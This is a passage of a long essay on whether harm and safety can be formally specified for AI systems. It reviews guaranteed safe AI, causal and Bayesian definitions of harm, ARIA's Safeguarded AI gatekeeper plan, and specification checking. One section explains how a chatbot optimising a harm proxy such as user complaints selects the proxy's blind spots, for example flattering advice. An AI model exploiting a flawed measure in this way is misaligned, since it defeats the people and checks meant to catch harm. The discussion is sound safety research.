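Some of the quicker checks are informal. Hartswood, Procter and colleagues (2002), in *Performance management in breast screening*, found that readers in different centres had developed ways of working together that helped keep their performance acceptable. Many of these practices depend on a second reader, and in MASAI most examinations no longer had one. In the 1990s, Hartswood and Procter raised this concern about replacing a second reader with a prompting system. The results show that the arrangement worked during the trial, with radiologists who had presumably learned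 their skills under double reading. Longer follow-up is needed to find out whether people who train mostly with a score beside them will read as well.

Alberdi and colleagues propose occasionally adding fictitious cases with wrong prompts to the normal workload, to remind readers that the detector makes errors. A clinic could also use these cases to measure, within months, how often its readers miss a cancer that the detector hasn't marked. Someone would have to choose cases that resemble the cancers the current detector misses, and replace them when the detector changes.

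## Harm as a formal property, and who checks the specification

In breast screening, the rate of interval cancers is a workable measure of harm, because nobody disputes that a missed tumour is bad and doctors usually find it within a few years. An AI system that answers any question or takes on any task can do damage in too many ways for one count to cover. Some researchers still hope to prove that such systems are safe, which requires either a formal definition of harm or a way to do without one.

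### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it does not.

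These components do the same jobs as the environment E, the property Φ and the verification program did for the emergency brake, but E has become far larger. Without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs, for instance that a chatbot's reply never contains a telephone number. With one, it could in principle check what happens after somebody reads the reply. Formally, the specification is a function

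ψ(π, m) ∈ [0, 1]

where π is the AI's policy, meaning how it chooses actions in response to what it has observed, and m is the world model. ψ could be the probability that nobody gets hurt.

People are hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could list a range of things each person might do, without giving probabilities, and that the verifier should check all of them. Someone has to choose this range carefully, because if the model of a household allows people to do anything, the verifier has to include the case where someone trips over the robot on purpose, and no policy will pass.

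Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to the specification by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded:

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by their general intuitions and preferences |
| 2 | Natural language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal conditions for limited properties that are fairly easy to express |
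| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks standing for some human concepts |
| 5 | Formal parts that an AI system writes and people audit |
| 6 | Hand-written formal conditions for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts |

The braking formula belongs at level 3, and a formula with a neural predicate for "pedestrian" belongs at level 4. Goguen's argument, if right, rules out level 7. Engineers would lose little, because much useful work needs only level 3. Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area.

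### A chatbot that never gives harmful advice

They also give an example that is much harder to specify, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and on many facts about that person's life. "Take two aspirins" is fine for most adults with a headache but risky for someone on blood thinners, so the world model would have to include which medicines the person takes.

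An engineer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice that it "believes" to be harmful. The specification would then not have to model the medicine cabinet, but someone would have to extract beliefs from a network whose weights nobody can interpret. "Harm" is also vague, in that people disagree about borderline cases. Better medical models would help with the aspirin case, and better tools for inspecting networks would help with extracting beliefs, but neither would determine whether it is harmful to encourage someone to give up a secure job for a career in music.

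The engineer may then settle for a proxy, something easier to measure that usually accompanies harm, such as user complaints. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can be reliable in ordinary use but fail once a system optimises for it. This is known as Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose the proxy wrongly passes one harmful answer in every thousand drafts. A chatbot that writes a single draft runs into the flaw 0.1 per cent of the time. A chatbot that writes 1,000 independent drafts and sends the one with the best score has at least one such answer to choose from with probability

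1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If the flawed answers tend to score well, perhaps because people rarely complain about flattering advice, the chatbot will often send one even though the proxy is as accurate as before.

This makes the et cetera problem worse than it was in the welfare office. Zimmerman's receptionist encountered an unlisted case by accident, but a system that optimises a proxy is in effect searching for such cases.

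### Harm as causation plus a baseline

As a starting point for a formal definition, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the approach of Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. It uses a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that describe how some depend on others. Anyone can ask what would have happened otherwise by setting a variable to a different value and recalculating everything that depends on it. To this the definition adds a utility u for each outcome, which measures how good it is for the person concerned, and a default utility d, which is roughly what the person could normally expect. In the simple version that Dalrymple and colleagues give, an action x harms someone if there is an alternative x′ such that

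x rather than x′ caused the outcome o rather than o′,
u(o) < d, and u(o) < u(o′)

Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car on a motorway that detects a stationary car ahead, which it would hit in eight seconds. Bob, in the driver's seat, is supposed to get ten seconds' warning before taking over, so the car doesn't warn him and steers into the safety fence. Bob is hurt, though much less badly than he would have been in the collision.

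Let the utility be 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.6 for the injury at the fence and 0.1 for the collision. Steering into the fence was not a harm compared with carrying on, because 0.6 is more than 0.1. But Bob says that if the car had warned him, he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back unhurt. If he is right, there was an alternative with a utility of 1, and whether the car harmed him depends on d. If we set d to 1 because people normally expect to get home unhurt, the car harmed him. If we set d to 0.6 because nobody in that emergency could expect better, it did not.

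Whether Bob could have managed the swerve is a factual question, and simulator experiments would at least show how many drivers can. Experiments cannot settle what he was entitled to expect, which resembles the choice of b in the formula for a safe following distance. A committee could set b once for a whole class of roads, but the default for a chatbot's advice may differ for each person who asks.

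The causal part of the definition does better. In another example, a military drone has to choose between two neighbouring camps, one of refugees and one of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. It bombs the refugees by mistake. They would have died anyway, so the bombing does no harm if we simply compare the outcome with what would otherwise have happened. But the definition of causation that Beckers and colleagues use also lets us hold fixed something that actually happened, in this case that the rebels did not kill the refugees. The refugees would then have survived if the drone had not bombed them, so the bombing harmed them, as nearly everyone would say.

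Their third case resembles breast screening. A system that is more accurate overall than people at reading brain scans misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family points out that a human would probably have found it. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about d, and they see the room for such disagreement as a merit of the definition. They have a point, since the two sides now know what they are arguing about. But that argument can take place after the patient has died, and a verifier needs the value of d before the system reads any scans.

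Other objections concern the formula itself. Richens, Beard and Thompson, who have a rival definition, argue in *Counterfactual harm* (2022) that this formula produces false positives, because an action can cause someone to fall below the default without being something we would want to call a harm. Sawant and Stensrud show in *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) that a definition based on what would otherwise have happened can rank three tuberculosis treatments in a circle. B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A.

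An invented example shows how circles like this can arise. Suppose we count how many patients do worse on one treatment than they would have done on another, and that the patients fall into three groups of equal size:

| Group | Best treatment | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 3 | A | C | B |

Two thirds of the patients do worse on treatment A than on B, two thirds do worse on B than on C, and two thirds do worse on C than on A. A specification that required a program to choose the least harmful treatment would therefore have no solution. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare treatments by their expected utility, which always gives a consistent ranking. This problem doesn't support the ethnomethodological critique, because it would exist even if everybody agreed on every utility, and a better formula removes it.

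### Leaving harm in ordinary language

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, do not require anyone to write the definition formally. They treat harm as an event H that either happens or does not, and developers may describe it in natural language. The system considers many theories τ about the world, and its uncertainty about how to interpret the description becomes part of its uncertainty about which theory is right. It weighs the theories by Bayes's rule:

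P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) · P(D | τ)

A theory gains weight if it was plausible to begin with and if it predicted the data D well.

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Following the majority is risky, because the member who is right may be in the minority. Following whoever predicts the most harm is safe, but one eccentric could then block everything. Their compromise is to find the theory with the largest value of

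P(τ | D) · P(H | x, τ, D)

where x is the proposed action in its context, and to use that theory's probability of harm as a cautious estimate.

Suppose a chatbot is about to recommend a three-day fast, and the system blocks any advice with an estimated probability of harm above 5 per cent. Three theories have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and give probabilities of harm of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.9. The third probability is so high because three days of misery count as harm under that theory. The system multiplies each theory's weight by its probability of harm, then uses the probability from the theory with the largest product as its estimate. The products are 0.006, 0.006 and 0.09, so the estimate is the third theory's 90 per cent and the system blocks the advice. Later, more evidence changes the weights to 0.65, 0.345 and 0.005. The products are now about 0.0065, 0.0069 and 0.0045, so the estimate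 is the second theory's 2 per cent and the system allows the advice.

Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough data, the cautious estimate is at least as high as the probability under the true theory. In the simpler of their two settings, the proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the true theory has nonzero prior probability.

This is an interesting response to Goguen, because the meaning of "harm" is no longer fixed in advance by the text and can shift as evidence comes in. However, the proof assumes that one theory is true and stays true. A theory can allow for people judging the same advice differently in different circumstances, as long as it includes those circumstances. It is harder to allow for people changing their minds. If they come to regard flattery as harmful, years of earlier data will support an interpretation that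 nobody holds any more. Bengio and colleagues also leave the process for producing information about harm to future work. Much of that information would presumably come from people's judgements, which would have the same problems as the labels on pictures of pedestrians.

A later version of the idea, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, concerns a system that estimates how likely statements in natural language are to be true. Its training data record most sources as claims, with details such as who made them and when. A forum post about the harmlessness of fasting is then evidence that somebody wrote it, not that fasting is harmless. A guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm, compared with saying nothing, by more than a limit α. If the probability of harm is 1 per cent with the answer and 0.1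 per cent without it, the difference is

ln[(0.01/0.99) / (0.001/0.999)] ≈ 2.3

so the guardrail withholds the answer if α is 2.

Silence is a sensible baseline here, much like the default utility, but it is not automatically safe. If a parent asks what to do about a swallowed battery, the probability of harm without an answer is already high, so an answer can easily pass. The safety argument is relative to what the data support, so even an honest predictor may underestimate a hazard if it has never had evidence of it. The paper also lists requirements for the step that turns raw text into claims with their context, but does not give an algorithm for it.

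### Whether the difficulty has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing program, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that guaranteed safe AI has not solved the problem ("you've just moved it around a bit"), because someone still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

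The talk's main example is a proposal by two of Dalrymple's co-authors to require machines that make DNA to verify that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress, because biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Other critics have argued that predicting what a new virus does would require simulating a whole human body for years. These critics think misinformation may be even harder, because a chatbot's developers cannot know who will pass a reply on, and a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context.

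Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this. Every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, they argue, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. It can also include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is proved safe in it for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

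With ε = 0.001, this falls from 99 per cent after ten steps to 37 per cent after a thousand. One of their suggestions is to run a system for a limited time and stop it unless it passes verification again.

Supporters also reply that a world model can be rough if its errors are on the safe side. For example, one could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a body, by checking each of the virus's proteins against the proteins on the surface of human cells and rejecting the sequence if any pair might let the virus in. This conservative condition would also block some useful gene therapies.

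The reply handles infection well, but it does so by replacing "harmful" with "able to enter a human cell". A sequence that did damage in some other way could still pass, so someone has to know which kinds of damage to include. It is hard to think of any physical condition that could replace "harmful" when applied to advice. Even some supporters of guaranteed safe AI concede that chatbots are not a promising use for it, because natural language is too open a domain. The two sides are therefore closer on harmful advice than their argument suggests.

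### ARIA's change of course

The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to put these ideas into practice in a programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple. The plan from early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and thereby help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

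In November 2025, when ARIA was about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the verification work, it announced that it was cancelling that part of the programme. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had improved faster than expected, and general models now seemed likely to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be worth selecting.

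Ammann's revised plan of May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI* moves the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. Ammann also reports that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between sites such as power stations and water systems.

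ARIA gives practical reasons for starting with software, including urgency and faster feedback. Neither of these implies that specifications of harm proved impossible to write, so the change is not evidence for the critique. Engineers do, however, know much better how to specify a firewall than how to specify good advice.

Ammann expects trust in verified systems to depend increasingly on "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which humans will have to understand and audit. Part of the programme aims to help people state their requirements when their knowledge is tacit, or when several parties each hold part of it. Goguen asked for much the same in the 1990s. One kind of specification in the plan limits the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". Like the default utility, this counterfactual is a choice of baseline. The car that steered Bob into the fence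 would satisfy this specification, because doing nothing would have been worse.

### Rules that a language model interprets

Level 2 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale is the main alternative to a formal definition. Developers write rules in ordinary language, and a language model interprets and applies them. Anthropic, for example, trains its models with a written "constitution".

A model given the instruction "do not give harmful advice" can take into account that the person asking about fasting has just mentioned an eating disorder, even though nobody listed that case. It can also supply an "unless", as Garfinkel's coders did. If the critique is about formal texts that operate with nobody able to overrule them, it has much less force here, because the model can depart from a rule's wording when following it would be silly. In this respect, level 2 handles the et cetera problem better than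 anything at level 3.

The drawback is that nobody can prove the model will comply. Its assessment of a piece of advice is the output of a neural network, so engineers can only compare a sample of its assessments with people's, as they do with a pedestrian detector. This comparison is harder when people disagree.

Language models can also misread very simple instructions. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A language model will typically choose the first meaning without mentioning the second. If several models chose it, their agreement might show only that they were trained on similar text.

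Dalrymple and colleagues point out that outsiders can inspect a formal specification and argue about it. They can do the same with a page of English, which many more of them can read, but they cannot tell from it how the model will interpret it in a given case. For payments and file deletions, developers can combine English instructions with a monitor that enforces a few formal rules regardless of how the model interprets the instructions, but there is no obvious formal rule for a monitor to enforce on advice.

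### Checking a specification against what people meant

AI systems now produce many machine-checked proofs. Lahiri's examples include VeriStruct, which verified nearly all the functions in 11 modules of code for storing data, and 3DGen, which turned the written standards for 20 network formats into programs with proofs of correctness. As with the emergency brake, such a proof does not show that the specification is what somebody wanted, and Lahiri argues that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

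Checking every specification by hand would take users far too long, so Lahiri proposes two automatic tests. They need a set of examples, each with an input i and a correct output o. A specification S is sound on these examples if it accepts all of them:

S(i, o) is true for every example (i, o)

To measure completeness, a program alters each correct output to get a wrong one, o′, and counts how often S notices:

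completeness = share of altered examples (i, o′) for which S(i, o′) is false

One of Lahiri's examples is a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two lists. It required that every element of the result be in both lists and that the result contain no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the specification accepts the right answer, [2, 3]. Of four wrong answers, it rejects [2, 3, 4] and [2, 2, 3] but accepts [2] and the empty list, so its completeness on this small sample is 50 per cent. A program that always returned an empty list would provably satisfy it. Requiring an element to be in the result if *and only if* it is in both lists repairs the specification, which then rejects all four wrong answers. In the whole set of specifications, the automatic tests found three with the wrong label and two that were inconsistent,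 all of which the human reviewers had missed.

Another method is to show the user carefully chosen cases. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, has a language model write several programs for the same request, finds an input for which their outputs differ, and prompts the user to pick the right one. In a study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 per cent. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but the effect is large. The result also fits the modest reading of the retrospective hypothesis, since people who could not state the requirement completely could recognise it in an example, which gave them some of the benefit of hindsight before anyone used the program.

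Specifications that language models write can also find real bugs. In one study, models wrote conditions from natural-language descriptions, and these conditions caught one in eight of the hundreds of bugs collected from large Java projects, including some that an older tool had missed. The best model in that study was GPT-4, so current models would probably catch more.

All these methods rely on somebody knowing the right output for a given input. Most people can immediately identify the common elements of two short lists, but a TiCoder user asked whether "give up your job and become a musician" is harmful advice might want to know who had asked for it. A set of approved answers about advice would closely resemble a labelled dataset, with no guarantee that it covered the next case. The completeness test would also need wrong answers that resemble a chatbot's real mistakes. For lists, an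 obvious mistake is to leave out an element, but advice can go wrong in less obvious ways.

In September 2025, specialists in software engineering and formal methods spent a week on such questions at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference centre. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports that the participants disagreed about what a specification is. Some used the word for a description of what a program should do, and others for almost anything engineers produce, including the code. They decided to discuss the properties of specifications instead, such as whether they are formal, readable or easy to change. The disagreement was a little like the one between the Lancaster engineers and sociologists over "semantics", although everyone at Dagstuhl came from a technical field.

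Validation means checking that a formal model corresponds to the world or to what people have in mind. A working group on validation reported that the field has no shared definition of a good specification and teaches the subject too little. Validation can take up much of the work. Pamela Zave, who took part in the group, reported that 62 per cent of the code in a formal model of computer networks was there only to validate the model.

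Participants hoped that language models would help with this, for example by suggesting several interpretations of an ambiguous requirement or listing awkward cases. One group firmly rejected using them for the verification itself. It also worried about bias when the same model writes both the program and the specification, because the same misunderstanding could appear in both and the proof would still succeed. Another group thought it a bad idea for people to use a language model to help them model a field they do not know, since they cannot tell when the model is wrong.

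The contribution closest to Goguen came from Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed, who questioned whether written requirements contain the information needed to formalise them. In a preliminary study, he compared how people and AI agents designed search-and-rescue drones. The agents wrote well-formed specifications, but they lost track of context and committed to details too early. Castillo-Effen calls the results "specifictions". People used knowledge that nobody had written down and reformulated the problem several times before formalising it. The agents may improve quickly, and a preliminary study of one task can't show that they will always lack this knowledge. But if the documents omit some of it, agents that read documents better will still have to ask people for it.

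That person then has to understand the specification well enough to notice a mistake. Chechik and colleagues describe an experiment in which 181 people answered questions about logical formulas. Formulas with fewer negations and other operators were easier to understand. In a study of students learning a formal language, those who wrote incorrect specifications received various kinds of hints, including pictures of counterexamples. Only hints that gave the exact location of the error improved their immediate performance, and none helped them remember more later. Showing people counterexamples is one of the main ways Dalrymple, Ammann and others hope AI will help people check specifications. Experts may use counterexamples better than students do, and TiCoder's questions about concrete outputs are easier to understand than a diagram of a logical error, but the method needs testing on the people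 who will have to rely on it.

A program that sorts someone's lists has one user, who can say what they want. The people whom a self-driving car or a chatbot might harm include many who never use it, and they may want different things. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society's limits on risk should ideally come from collective deliberation, and part of ARIA's programme concerns how groups with different attitudes to risk could agree on a specification. A group can vote on a value for α or d, but its members may still disagree, after the chatbot has given a particular piece of advice, about whether that advice did harm.

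## Which premises carry over, and what stays formalisable

Whether each of Goguen's four premises holds for a learned system often depends more on the safety property than on the fact that the system is learned. The premises are general claims about people and texts, so his argument covers both whether a piece of advice did harm and whether a car ran somebody over, but people who disagree about the first are unlikely to disagree about the second.

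### Whether people settle the verdict in the situation

Interactions on streets and in conversations best support the premise that people decide in each situation what counts as meeting a requirement. The family's wave gave the self-driving car permission to go, but that permission lapsed a few seconds later. An ethnomethodologist can add that even "collision" has unclear boundaries, since a car can nudge a plastic bag without doing harm, or force a cyclist into a hedge without hitting anything.

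Most of the failures people fear, such as the Cruise car dragging a pedestrian, are far from borderline. If competent people always reach the same verdict on a case, there is a fixed verdict for a formula to match.

People can also settle a requirement together in advance. *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk* (Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart, 2024), a study of how practitioners handle the risks of AI, quotes the research director of a medical device company. According to the director, when a new device has no predecessor to compare it with, the company may ask well-known experts to state the minimum accuracy for a viable system. It then has to persuade the regulator that these were the right experts. This is the kind of negotiation Goguen described, but it takes place in a meeting and produces a number that a program can check.

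The premise therefore holds for yielding and harmful advice but mostly fails for collisions. For many properties in between, people set a parameter once and do not have to decide each case.

### Whether the competence is tacit

The premise that competence is partly tacit applies, if anything, more strongly to learned systems than to the ones Goguen studied. Machine learning has made tacit knowledge much less of an obstacle to building such systems, but not to specifying them. Engineers can build a pedestrian detector from labelled examples without asking anyone to state a rule for recognising pedestrians, but the examples do not supply the definition of a pedestrian that a proof would need.

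However, checking a safety property may not require tacit competence. An air traffic controller who spots a future conflict in a rack of paper strips may be unable to explain how, but measuring the distance between two aircraft on a radar recording takes no such skill. The premise matters only when the property contains a word that people apply using competence they cannot describe.

### Whether anyone can list the situations

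Learned systems face the same open world as other systems and have weak points of their own. Another practitioner in the study by Crabtree and colleagues, a cyber-security expert named Robert, explained that emergency braking depends on light-sensitive sensors, so an attacker might trigger a car's brakes by flashing headlights at the sensors. Drivers also flash their headlights for many innocent reasons. The device company's staff worried about dust on images and patients who could not hold still. Both might have been absent from the training data, and the network could mistake their effects for disease or miss disease that they obscured.

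The best reply is that a general statement covers cases nobody has listed. The ACAS Xu property about an intruder straight ahead covers infinitely many combinations of distance, angle and speed. A monitor that checks each payment as the agent requests it does not have to foresee any of them. What people do have to foresee is whatever the proof assumes. In a contract of the form

A ⇒ G

an unlisted situation can make the assumption A false. The theorem remains true, but it no longer applies to what is happening on the road. So the premise carries over to learned systems mainly as a doubt about A.

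Regulators often respond by limiting the situations a system will face. According to Rene, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed one company to sell its image-reading software only for the camera model it had been tested on. Manufacturers of medical devices also train a network and then "cement" it so that it cannot keep learning in use. These measures make it much easier to check whether the assumptions hold, though they do not produce a complete list of situations.

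### Whether the text fixes its meaning in advance

A formal text must have a fixed meaning before anyone can prove anything from it. Goguen and Luqi considered this a practical weakness because requirements change constantly, and a proof of one statement is hard to adapt to a slightly different one.

That complaint is somewhat weaker now that machines write proofs. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Proofs about large networks face other obstacles, but for ordinary software an engineer may soon be able to change a specification and have a new proof within days. Someone still has to notice that the specification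 needs changing, and the old version applies until they do.

The premise that a formula has a fixed meaning fails when the formula uses a network as a predicate, because retraining the network changes that meaning. Freezing the weights, as the device manufacturers do, makes the premise true again.

All four premises are at least roughly true of yielding, so the weaker form of Goguen's conclusion follows, which is that nobody can be sure beforehand that a formula will agree with people's verdicts. The argument fails for the safe following distance because people don't settle that verdict in the situation. It fails even though driving takes tacit skill and nobody can list all the roads.

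### Limits on behaviour

Goguen was mostly criticising systems that had to fit into people's work. A safety property may limit what a system does without describing anybody's work. Rene's company builds laser devices whose safety system runs on a separate electronic board that the software cannot access. If the board detects that the device is no longer safe, it switches off the power or closes a shutter. It does this without any model of how a clinician examines a patient.

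An ethnomethodologist would answer that a limit can change work it does not describe. If a car keeps a 43-metre gap, for example, other drivers may move into it. Choosing the right limit also requires knowing the work, as with the air traffic controllers who deliberately put flights on conflicting paths for a while. This is a good reason to study the work before choosing a limit and again after introducing it, though not to expect every limit to fail.

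### Conservative conditions

A safety formula also does not have to agree with people's verdicts in every case. Let D be the set of situations that people would judge dangerous, and C the set that the formula forbids. A complete formalisation would need C = D, but safety needs only

D ⊆ C

Sometimes a physical bound is enough to show that C contains D, even if nobody has defined D. For example, a car that never comes within a metre of anyone has not run anyone over, however people define the phrase.

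The ethnomethodologist answers that extra caution creates work for other people. Rene's company developed an AI that either classified an image or returned "I don't know". At one setting, it handled 90 per cent of the images and left the rest to the customer's staff, which some customers were unhappy about. The company could make the AI answer more often, but then it would make more mistakes, and Rene described complicated discussions with customers about which they preferred.

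Caution can also be dangerous. Robert imagined a control system that stops the car when it cannot tell what state the brakes are in. That sounds sensible for one car, but Robert asked what would happen if 40 million vehicles did it within an hour. The robotaxis that held up traffic in San Francisco during the power cut were a small example of this. In the notation above, stopping sometimes belongs to D. If every available action in a situation is dangerous, a formula that forbids all of D leaves the car no permitted action.

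Conservative conditions therefore work best when the system has an action that is safe whatever else is going on. The laser can close its shutter. A payment agent can usually wait for a person, although a late payment may occasionally do harm. A car on a public road has such an action only some of the time.

### Skill without accountability

A learned component may also pick up competence that no rule states, which is a gain over Goguen's targets. The ethnomethodologist would still object that it lacks accountability in Garfinkel's sense. Dourish and Button report Garfinkel's view that people produce an action and recognise it by the same procedures. The pedestrians in Liberman's study, for instance, showed drivers that they were crossing by the way they crossed. A network trained only to reach its destination will not necessarily move in a way that others can read, as passengers discovered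 with the airport robots.

Accountability in the everyday sense is also lost, because nobody can ask most networks why they did something. A language model will answer the question, but its answer need not describe what produced the decision. The people responsible may not know either. Robert had encountered a braking system with about 20 sensors, all augmented by machine learning. The safety engineers who had to sign off on it said, "There is no machine learning on my vehicle."

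How much these losses matter depends on who needs the account and how soon. The Swedish screening trial suggests that a system can be safe without giving reasons. But a driver at a junction has only a second or two to work out what the other car is doing, and good average results do not help with that. Designers can restore some of what is missing by using speed and position as signals, as Brown and two colleagues proposed. This would make the car's behaviour easier to understand, but it would not help an investigator find out why the car misinterpreted another road user.

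### Risk as practitioners know it

Crabtree and colleagues apply ethnomethodology directly to AI safety. They use "general calculus" for frameworks that prescribe how to reason about risk in any setting, such as impact assessments, standards and the European Union's AI Act. They contrast these with "iterable epistopics", a term from the sociologist Michael Lynch. An epistopic is a topic of knowledge, such as measurement or proof, as people deal with it in their own work. It is iterable because researchers can study it in other workplaces and add to what they know.

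In one example, Rene compares disease screening in Scotland and England. Scotland had a small, tightly controlled service. In England, images went from the lowest-paid staff up through several more expensive grades. Putting the automation at two different points in the English workflow gave two different sensitivities and specificities. Any property a verifier had proved of the network would have been the same at both points.

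David, the company's principal data scientist, added that which kind of error is worse depends on the disease. If the disease progresses slowly, a patient whom the system misses will probably come back and have another chance to be diagnosed. A false alarm may then do more harm, because it worries the patient and uses up a referral. An acceptance criterion that suits one disease could therefore be wrong for another, even with the same software.

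Crabtree and colleagues conclude that general frameworks are necessary but not sufficient. Their evidence consists of about five hours of conversation with five people, which they defend by arguing that qualitative research depends on insight, not numbers. This defence is fair if the aim is to show that a kind of risk exists, but it leaves open how common the risk is. They also accept that these discussions could be called interviews, which Goguen and Luqi had ruled out as data for ethnomethodology because people in an interview are not doing the work they talk about.

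Crabtree and colleagues also write that, to the best of their knowledge, general frameworks contain none of the risks they found. This seems too strong, since they cite rules on foreseeable misuse, compatible hardware and retraining. Their evidence better supports the weaker claim that the frameworks include many of the risks but give practitioners no method for finding them. The AI Act, for instance, requires developers to give due consideration to the user and the environment, without specifying how.

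In a formal specification, most of this knowledge belongs in the assumptions. "The images come from the camera model we tested" is easy to formalise and check. "Staff will look carefully at every image the AI leaves to them" is equally important but not easy to formalise or check.

### Aircraft five miles apart

If the critique ruled out every exact requirement, it would prove too much, because some exact requirements have worked for decades. Air traffic controllers have to keep aircraft at least a published distance apart. In much of the airspace that airliners use between airports, the minimum under radar control is 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. For all aircraft i and j that are not the same,

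G [horizontal(i, j) ≥ 5 miles ∨ vertical(i, j) ≥ 1,000 feet]

where ∨ means "or". This is a safety property in the strict sense. A computer can check it from radar data, and collisions between airliners that controllers are keeping apart in this way are extremely rare.

The formula leaves out almost everything that controllers do. Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same height, each at 480 knots, so that they approach each other at 16 miles a minute. If a controller has one of them climb at 1,500 feet a minute, it needs 40 seconds to gain 1,000 feet. In that time the gap shrinks by 10.7 miles, so the climb has to begin when the aircraft are at least

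5 + 10.7 = 15.7 miles

apart. The minimum and a little arithmetic determine the last moment for acting. They do not determine which aircraft should climb, whether a third one is already up there, or whether a busy pilot will respond straight away. Controllers work these things out with their strips, their colleagues and what they know about the traffic that day.

An ethnomethodologist is therefore right that situated work keeps the aircraft apart, but this does not make the minimum an incomplete requirement. In the regatta specification, the Stewards' decisions determined the winner, so the formula's content depended on their judgement. Controllers' judgement affects whether the aircraft stay five miles apart, but it isn't needed to establish whether they did.

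The minimum is also conservative, since two aircraft that pass 4.9 miles apart may be in no danger. The people involved have agreed to treat the case as a breach anyway, and it took regulators, investigators and a good deal of training to make that agreement last. As a result, people now judge whether the minimum was kept in line with the formula.

This refutes the claim that situatedness limits every use of a formalism in the same way, but not the more careful view of Goguen and Luqi, who expected narrow, orderly domains to formalise well.

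Suppose a network replaced the controller in this example, and a monitor blocked any instruction that would immediately break the minimum. If the two aircraft were 6 miles apart, they would reach the 5-mile limit in less than four seconds, and no instruction could then prevent a breach. The monitor therefore has to look ahead, which requires assumptions about how fast aircraft can climb and how long pilots take to respond. The formula for a safe following distance already contains such assumptions, but the separation minimum can omit them because skilled people anticipate conflicts.

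### Proof as a social process

A more radical critic may argue that proving and certifying are things people do in particular situations, so a proof is no firmer than the practices around it. In computer science this line of thought goes back to *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), which argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by talking about it, refereeing it, finding other proofs and using the result. In one of its examples, American and Japanese topologists reached contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but could not find a mistake in either. Opinion shifted only after a third group's proof agreed with the American result.

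De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) thought program verification was "bound to fail" because a formal verification would be far too long and dull for anyone to read, and so could never go through the social process by which mathematicians come to accept a proof. They also predicted that a verifier, if anyone managed to build one, would never print "VERIFIED" for a real program. *Is truth futureproof?* (2026), a workshop paper on mechanised proof, opens with the "bound to fail" passage. In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) recalls that the editor of a collection of classic papers passed on a colleague's complaint about the 1979 paper's "polemical overreach".

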